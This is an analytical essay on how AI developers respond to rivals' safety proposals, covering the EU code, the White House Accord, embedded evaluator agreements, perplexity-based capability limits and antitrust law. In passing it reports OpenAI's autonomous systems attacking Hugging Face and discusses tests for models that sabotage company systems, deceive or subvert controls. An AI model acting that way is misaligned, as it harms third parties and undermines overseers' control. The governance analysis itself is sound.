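Independent experts drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its safety chapter covers many of the same topics as the companies' policies. Signatories must define tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. A company therefore has to consider more dangerous capabilities before its model has them, as Anthropic's safety levels had required.

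Comparing who accepted the neutral code with who had published a voluntary policy gives a mixed picture:

| Company | Published its own policy by December 2025 | Response to the European code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed all of it |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed all of it |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed all of it |
| Mistral | No | Signed all of it |
| xAI | Yes | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
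| Meta | Yes | Declined to sign |

Of these six companies, only Mistral signed the neutral European code without having published its own safety framework, though it had promised one in Seoul. Meta was the only company with a published policy to refuse the code, and its policy contained all nine of METR's elements.

Meta and xAI publicly objected to the content of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, not to who wrote it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the AI Act required. xAI supported the safety chapter but said other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it objected to the copyright rules. Companies have reason to give principled-sounding explanations in public, so we can't rule out other motives. But xAI accepted the chapter closest to its own safety framework and rejected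 rules on subjects that its framework didn't cover.

Mistral may have signed the EU's code for its legal advantages rather than because it preferred a neutral author. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, and the European market is especially important to Mistral, a French company. Mistral had no similar legal reason to publish the policy it had promised in Seoul. The effect of authorship would be clearer if companies could choose between a neutral code and a rival's code with the same legal advantages, but the EU offered only one code.

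### When the law requires a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose related duties. According to Williams and Freund, the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws. ARC Evals had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as a way to try out rules that governments might later adopt.

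A law can spread a competitor's idea to companies that would never have taken it from the competitor. If a developer without a policy publishes one to comply with California's law, it will be following a practice that began with ARC Evals and Anthropic, but it will be doing so because the state requires it. Its policy would not be evidence that it had voluntarily adopted Anthropic's idea or that a neutral author had persuaded it.

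The laws may also have influenced companies before taking effect. The British government was already discussing such frameworks in 2023, and a company that published one in early 2025 might have done so to prepare for regulation or to influence it, so no date clearly separates voluntary policies from compulsory ones. Policies published before the Seoul commitments are the least affected by later laws, but only three companies, including Anthropic, had published one by then.

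Companies still have some choice under these laws. California requires a framework but lets each developer write its own, so a company can borrow a rival's thresholds, use METR's examples or start from scratch. Companies can also promise more than the law requires. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If a competitor adopted a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy, the legal requirement to publish a framework would not explain why.

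## How AI companies answered each other's safety proposals in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic made a voluntary safety pledge on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI promised within hours to do the same. By the end of the month, the White House and a forum of evaluators had also issued texts calling for outside evaluation. Companies could therefore take up a similar idea from a rival, a government or a neutral body. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements with evaluators, so we can compare those agreements with their pledges.

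### Praise and promises on September 12

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. He argued that companies needed to slow the development of their models, and warned that AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded how the leaders of three competitors replied that day:

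| Time | Who | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

All three named Amodei, although the economic models suggest that close competitors will avoid giving each other credit. Musk endorsed his rival's essay even though he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But a company gives up almost nothing by praising an essay, and none of these replies committed anyone to a particular pace.

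Amodei's proposal on evaluators was more specific. He wanted leading developers to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Musk and Hassabis made no such promise in their replies, so only Altman's reply counts as even nominal adoption.

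Altman also said that he would welcome a federal framework for AI safety, but that OpenAI didn't need to wait for Congress to pass a law or grant an antitrust exemption. In the worked example of Alder and Birch, Birch put off adopting Alder's text when it expected a committee to produce another. Altman expected, or at least hoped for, a neutral text from the government, but still promised to act on a rival's.

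He had a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic. OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made his promise after details of the attack had alarmed the field. A company that has just had a serious accident gains more than its competitors from inviting inspectors in, regardless of who suggested it.

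### A government accord that a rival drafted

On September 29, President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, where six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The one-page text calls for four layers of control:

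- internal controls that track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It sets no penalties or timeline.

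The White House issued the Accord, but Zuckerberg, whose company competes with most of the signatories, apparently wrote it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he sent a draft round before the lunch and that Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and government officials had helped shape the text. These accounts rely on unnamed people, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organizations reached the same conclusion separately.

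If the reports are right, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all accepted a text that a rival had drafted. They probably knew this, since the guests had received the draft from Zuckerberg. Huang was well placed to persuade them because Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and gains when the whole industry avoids a crackdown. The White House's name may have helped too, but the companies had simpler reasons to sign. Deutscher notes that the six already followed several of the recommended practices, and any guest who refused would have had to do it in front of the president.

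Meta's part in the Accord also helps to explain why it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice. Both texts came out under a government's name, so Meta evidently doesn't object to that. But the code is long and tied to a law, while the Accord, which Meta helped to write, is a single page that no one can enforce.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. They may not have wanted to endorse Meta's text, may have wanted their lawyers to read it first, or may have seen little point in promising to do what they already did. Microsoft, at least, probably did not object to outside evaluation, because eleven days earlier an open letter from evaluators had cited a post by Nadella as one of the industry's calls for it.

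Later changes to the Accord depend on the companies, whose representatives are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This gives the signatories much of the steward's role. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord as a start. But Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings showed the danger of leaving companies to oversee themselves.

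### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit whose ideas had shaped the first frontier AI safety policies. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could examine that information and tell the public what they concluded.

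EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to Akinai (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive details from a report, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions.

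These terms differed sharply from METR's earlier ones. On October 20, METR published a review that it had agreed to write before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. Because the company and the evaluator were the same in both cases, the contrast is fairly good evidence that Anthropic changed its conduct after Amodei's pledge.

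In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a judgment Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

Readers can't check most of the evidence behind the broader findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it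 could and couldn't discuss.

The redactions are an example of a problem in the economic models, where a careful company keeps its results private because they would help its competitors. An evaluator can partly solve this problem by vouching for evidence the public never sees, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to test whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception, and it set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot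 with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects further details of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records and test results, and employees OpenAI has approved in advance | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
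| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions | Two reports, but claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

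The companies differ most on access. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", the standard that Altman had endorsed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

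An evaluator who sees only selected records can check the claims a company chooses to make. Problems the company has overlooked or left out are much harder to find without unplanned conversations with staff, who may hesitate to talk if they fear for their jobs.

The agreements differ less on disclosure. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

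METR has broad access at Anthropic but a narrower assignment at OpenAI, where it plans to examine misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run. Because the same evaluator works with both companies, the difference can't be due to OpenAI choosing a less ambitious partner.

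OpenAI took nine weeks to turn a competitor's proposal into signed agreements, but the agreements gave evaluators less than Altman had promised. The gap may narrow in early 2027, when Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access, although the two sides haven't settled the details.

### Why OpenAI may have credited the Accord

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November program as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September 12 promise. He took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger commitment. Anthropic had cited both Amodei's essay and the Accord when it announced its work with METR.

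One explanation is that OpenAI preferred to credit a government instead of a rival. If so, the name on the Accord's cover mattered more than who drafted it, because the press had widely reported by November that Zuckerberg did. But Altman had praised Amodei by name in September, when far more people were paying attention. If OpenAI had been embarrassed to follow Anthropic, it would more likely have stayed quiet then.

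The difference in wording offers a simpler explanation. According to Anthropic's summary of the Accord, companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI's program plausibly meets that pledge, but it does not provide employee-like access. A company that delivers less than it promised has good reason to cite the weaker of two promises, whoever wrote them. OpenAI had also formally signed the Accord, whereas Altman had made his promise in a social media post.

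OpenAI's next announcement could help distinguish these explanations. If it eventually grants employee-like access and still credits only the Accord, it will look more likely that OpenAI was reluctant to acknowledge Anthropic. If it mentions Altman's pledge when it grants that access, it was probably avoiding comparison with a standard it hadn't met.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Companies also had a neutral text to use. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every leading AI company to accept five conditions:

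1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write.
2. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

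The letter is more specific than Amodei's pledge. For example, it would permit redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. This fits the economic models, which suggest that people propose more specific rules when they won't have to follow them.

Neither company meets all five conditions. Anthropic comes close on access, but it can redact any non-public information, which is more than the letter allows. OpenAI has embedded several organizations with different skills, and Transluce can reach the board's committee. But OpenAI falls well short on access, and Goodfire's independence is doubtful. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

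OpenAI told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The letter, which had been public for two months by then, cited an existing standard, AEF-1, that sets out operating conditions for outside evaluations. OpenAI's statement is more defensible if it refers to what embedded evaluators should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that there are no settled methods for testing whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Evaluators who are given access therefore still have to decide what counts as a reassuring result.

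OpenAI never announced that it was adopting AEF-1, but the evaluator Transluce has said it will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. OpenAI will therefore appear in a report that follows AEF-1. A neutral standard could spread this way if evaluators used it at every company, as auditors bring their own procedures to each client.

The forum is neutral between AI companies, but many of its supporters have a stake in how much evaluation the companies accept. Transluce's chief executive and people at METR and SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Evaluators would benefit professionally from secure funding and more access. A developer could suspect the letter of bias for the same reason Birch suspected Alder's sensors, though the evaluators would ask the same of all the developer's rivals.

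An earlier project suggests that a nonprofit can bring competitors together if it asks for less. In February and March 2026, before Amodei's pledge, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks of AI agents working inside the companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from a few redactions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

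Google and Meta had already opened their models to METR, but as of early December neither they nor SpaceXAI appear to have announced anything like the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta may be more willing to accept a nonprofit's invitation than to follow a rival's example. A simpler possible explanation is that they prefer a pilot lasting about a month to hosting outsiders permanently and giving them company laptops.

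### Public alarm, elections and legal caution

These promises came under unusual pressure. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity, and Berkowitz noted that, 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress had realized they could win votes by cracking down on AI. A company might have endorsed any respectable safety proposal in those weeks. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

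His suspicion resembles the theory of raising rivals' costs. The evaluator pledge doesn't fit that theory well, because Anthropic accepted the cost first and no rule required others to follow.

Public alarm can explain why so many companies spoke on the same day, but it affected all of them, so it can't easily explain why they later acted differently. The elections can't explain everything either. OpenAI announced its assessors thirteen days after the vote, when a company interested only in the campaign could have dropped the promise, though OpenAI may have begun negotiating well before then. OpenAI's own accidents better explain why it followed Anthropic when Google and Meta did not.

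Antitrust law gives companies more reason for caution about some proposals than others. The law, which figured in a lawsuit that September, restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. A company can let evaluators into its own offices without making any agreement with a rival, and Altman recognized this when he said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. A shared limit on how capable models may become is much closer to the kind of agreement that worries antitrust lawyers.

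### A measure proposed by OpenAI

The roles reversed on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would promise not to cross the limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Amodei's essay had also called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, so the two companies already shared the general aim.

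Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The usual definition is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ],

where *N* is the number of words or word fragments in a test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next at step *i*. If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to one word and 1/8 to the next, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction.

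OpenAI published perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity as usually defined can't be less than 1, so these scores must be on another scale. Companies would have to agree on that scale and on the test text before they could compare their models.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman backed the idea of limits on AI capability. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without such limits, and said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real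 competitive cost". They didn't propose a level for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

A rival could reasonably object to using perplexity as the measure even if a university had proposed it. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would restrain the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, but companies could still improve their models through reinforcement learning afterward. A company could also evade the limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test text while keeping its other skills. OpenAI's own conduct supports the concern about reinforcement learning. Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing that kind of training to improve safety.

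Self-interest could still influence which technical objections a company raises. If more of Anthropic's progress came from better text prediction and more of OpenAI's from reinforcement learning, a limit on perplexity would constrain Anthropic first. The problem would remain if a neutral body issued the same limit. Perplexity scores from every developer on the same test text would help outsiders see which companies a given limit would constrain.

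OpenAI's proposal contains no specific limit for rivals to accept or reject, so it provides no evidence yet of whether they would refuse one because of who wrote it. If OpenAI proposes a specific limit and METR or a government then endorses the same number, comparing Anthropic's responses to the proposal and the endorsement would help show whether the author matters.

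## Designing AI safety commitments that rivals will adopt

OpenAI proposed common limits without naming anyone to enforce them or settling who would write and amend the final rules. The choice of who fills these roles determines which obstacles a rival still faces. The rival may distrust the text or the people who can change it, be embarrassed to follow a competitor, find the rule too expensive, or have to wait years for a version it trusts.

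### One rule under five designs

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the robot makers, now train advanced AI models too. The rule requires a model to pass an outside test before anyone inside the company uses it. The test looks for signs that the model could sabotage the company's own systems. A model can do damage before release because companies use their newest models to write code and help train the next ones. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic made a looser promise to publish a discussion of a risky internal model within 30 days of determining that the policy covered it, by which time staff might already be using the model.

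The rule also delays the use of new models. If Alder finishes a new model every eight weeks and the test takes two weeks, its newest model goes unused for a quarter of the time.

| Design | Who drafts | Who issues | Who amends | Who checks | How Birch could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Alder | Alder, then a nonprofit | The nonprofit | Evaluators the nonprofit approves | Wait for the handover, then ask for exceptions |
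| Joint drafting | All the companies | Their industry forum | The companies, by vote | Evaluators the forum chooses | Block or weaken the text in committee |
| Separate frameworks | Each company | Each company | Each company | A body that judges whether the rules are equivalent | Loosen its rule after approval |
| Government text | Industry | A government | The government, with industry's advice | A regulator or outside auditors | Lobby for a vague text, or decline to sign if it is voluntary |
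| Expert text | Independent experts | A public agency | The experts or the agency | The agency | Refuse, or sign only some chapters |

A handover avoids delay because Birch can use Alder's text on the day it appears. Once the nonprofit takes over, Birch no longer has to fear Alder's amendments, but it may still distrust the first edition. Alder might have written the test around monitoring tools that its engineers already run and that Birch would need months to build. The nonprofit could check the text for clauses that favor Alder in this way before accepting it. Birch would still be somewhat embarrassed to adopt a rule that everyone remembers as Alder's, and it would still lose two weeks on every model.

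Joint drafting spares Birch embarrassment and gives it a say in the text. It can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of testing if the companies all start on the same day, because Alder then doesn't fall two weeks behind each time it tests a model. But agreement takes time, and Birch can weaken the rule without opposing it. If Birch persuades the committee that "use" means use by more than a hundred employees, or that an updated version of an old model isn't a new one, the rule won't require tests for most models.

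When each company keeps its own framework, nobody has to credit a rival or negotiate a common text, but it is hard for the outside body to judge whether two different rules are equally safe. Alder might forbid all use before the test, while Birch lets twenty engineers use the model on isolated computers during it. Birch may distrust the body's decision about whether its rule is as safe as Alder's. Approval should lapse whenever a company changes its text, or Birch could win approval for a strict rule and then relax it. Separate frameworks also don't shorten the wait for a company that matches Alder's rule.

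A government's name can spare companies the embarrassment of following a rival, as when they signed the White House Accord, which Meta's chief executive had apparently drafted. If the text becomes law, Birch can't gain two weeks by ignoring it, although a foreign competitor might. A law may take years, while a voluntary text can appear within days. Neither form removes a bias that industry drafters wrote into the text. A reluctant company can also get most of what it wants before publication. The Accord calls for an outside auditor to verify a company's controls, a much weaker requirement than keeping a model out of use until it passes.

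Independent experts have no product to favor, so a framework they write removes most of the distrust and loss of face that come with adopting a rival's. But because they don't pay for compliance, they may write rules that companies refuse. Meta rejected the European Union's expert-drafted code, and xAI signed only one chapter. Legal benefits for signatories can offset some of the cost of compliance, but drafting and consultation still take time.

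The main obstacle to a rule like this one is probably the disadvantage of adopting it first, and only a law or a simultaneous start does much to reduce that. Going first with a shared format for incident reports is far less of a disadvantage, so a handover might be enough there.

### Anthropic's answer to rivals that don't follow

A company can also make its promise depend on what rivals do. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a table with a row for each dangerous ability. One column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do. Another lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

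The columns differ most for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, making two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. On its own, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, and publish risk reports with outside review. The standard in the industry-wide column is a strong argument that neither the most capable governments nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

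Three further commitments connect the columns:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary.
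- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The last commitment is unusual because it obliges Anthropic to learn from rivals, though it doesn't require Anthropic to use a rival's text or credit the rival. The commitment to match every competitor's protections is harder to trigger. If four relevant competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it (0.8⁴). Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had. If every developer made the same conditional promise about the outside test, each could wait for proof that the others had started. A neutral body could break the deadlock by collecting signatures that take effect only once everyone has signed, and then checking compliance.

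Critics think the division weakens Anthropic's commitment. Williams and Freund explain that the older policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors weren't taking equivalent measures. The new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. Some people lost trust in the company because they had taken its promise to pause as binding, even though the older policy allowed that exception. Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report justifying release despite unacceptable risk won't cause the same reaction. They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for other companies, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

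They still prefer the new version to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The criticism seems strongest where a safeguard would help even if only one company used it. If Alder's model could sabotage Alder's systems, testing it first protects Alder whatever Birch does. Waiting for rivals makes more sense for safeguards so slow or expensive that a careful company would fall behind a careless one.

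### What American law lets competitors agree

Joint drafting carries a legal risk that a company acting alone avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright, but judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Greater safety may not count as such a benefit. In a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding would prevent unsafe construction.

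Companies have also used respected standards bodies against their rivals. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading manufacturer of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official reply that cast doubt on the safety of a competing device, and his company's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it gained nothing, because its volunteers had appeared to act with its authority.

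In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic pipe in its model electrical code. They recruited people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it narrowly lost. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that turn the code into law, which companies may generally do. The court rejected this defense because companies with a financial interest had distorted a private body's process.

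Both bodies looked neutral. For the outside-test rule, the nonprofit's procedures would therefore matter more than appearing neutral. They should prevent Alder's employees from ruling on whether Birch's isolated computers meet the standard, or from filling a meeting the day before a vote.

Congress gave standards organizations some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting, and an organization that notifies the antitrust agencies faces actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The organization has to use open and balanced procedures. The act doesn't protect the companies that sit on the organization's committees, and it excludes agreements on prices or the division of markets. An informal working group of AI companies would probably not qualify.

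Four AI subscribers are testing how the law applies to a slowdown. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains their theory that subscribers pay the same price but get a worse product than competition would have given them. If a $20 subscription would have bought a service worth $25 and now buys one worth $22, the loss is $3 a month, or $9 once damages are tripled. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no such effect on products has appeared yet.

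As of October 3, the court had not certified a class and the companies hadn't responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23. No court has yet decided whether the alleged agreement existed or would be illegal.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to collective restraint, which the complaint calls a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself. On their view, Alder could test its own models before using them, and its rival Birch could decide to do the same. It would be legally riskier for each to promise to hold back untested models if the other did, or for both to accept a rule that took effect only when everyone signed. A common method for running the test would carry less legal risk than either,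 because it doesn't limit when anyone may use a model.

The lawsuit also gives companies a new reason not to credit a rival. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Elon Musk's "Dario is right" and Sam Altman's agreement with Dario Amodei are now evidence of an alleged conspiracy. Legal advice might be another reason OpenAI credited the White House Accord in November rather than Altman's earlier promise.

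Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E also sees room for joint work under existing law, through several routes that he argues offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

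The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could help by stating in the new guidelines whether competitors may agree to hold back a model until it passes a safety test.

### The case against neutral bodies

A neutral body may end up serving its largest members. When David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, he suspected them of seeking "regulatory capture", or control over the rules meant to restrain them. Others made similar charges about the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption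 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The companies' best reply to Sacks is to act first, as he demanded. Before any rule required it, OpenAI paused training and Anthropic decided to let evaluators in. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, whereas a company trying to burden small rivals would want the opposite. Trump questioned why the companies would seek regulation that he thought could bankrupt them, and if he is right about the cost, regulatory capture is a poor explanation for why they seek it.

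A particular rule may still be unfair. An outside test that costs $5 million is a small expense for a company that spends billions on its models, but it could ruin a new company. The drafters could reduce the burden on new companies by applying the rule only to the most capable models, or by charging each company in proportion to its spending.

Bodies that need every member's consent also end up with weak rules. Suppose five companies would accept tests lasting at most 0, 3, 7, 14 and 21 days. A rule that needed all five to agree would require no testing. Three companies would accept a 7-day test, giving 21 days of testing per round of models, while two would accept a 14-day test, giving 28. The stricter rule results in more testing, although the companies that stay out may be the ones that most need testing.

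A slow committee also struggles when the technology changes quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years, and a body working at the Internet Engineering Task Force's average pace would have finished one standard in that time. Some of Anthropic's changes corrected problems. Its first policy called for comprehensive tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because teams were having to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. A neutral body might have taken another year to fix that mistake, but it would also have made dropping a promise just before the deadline harder for a company. One compromise is to have the full membership approve the rule that models must pass an outside test, and let a small technical panel update the test.

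The people who run the test may depend on the companies for money and access. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. It also warns against choosing teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, and the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and contains significant redactions.

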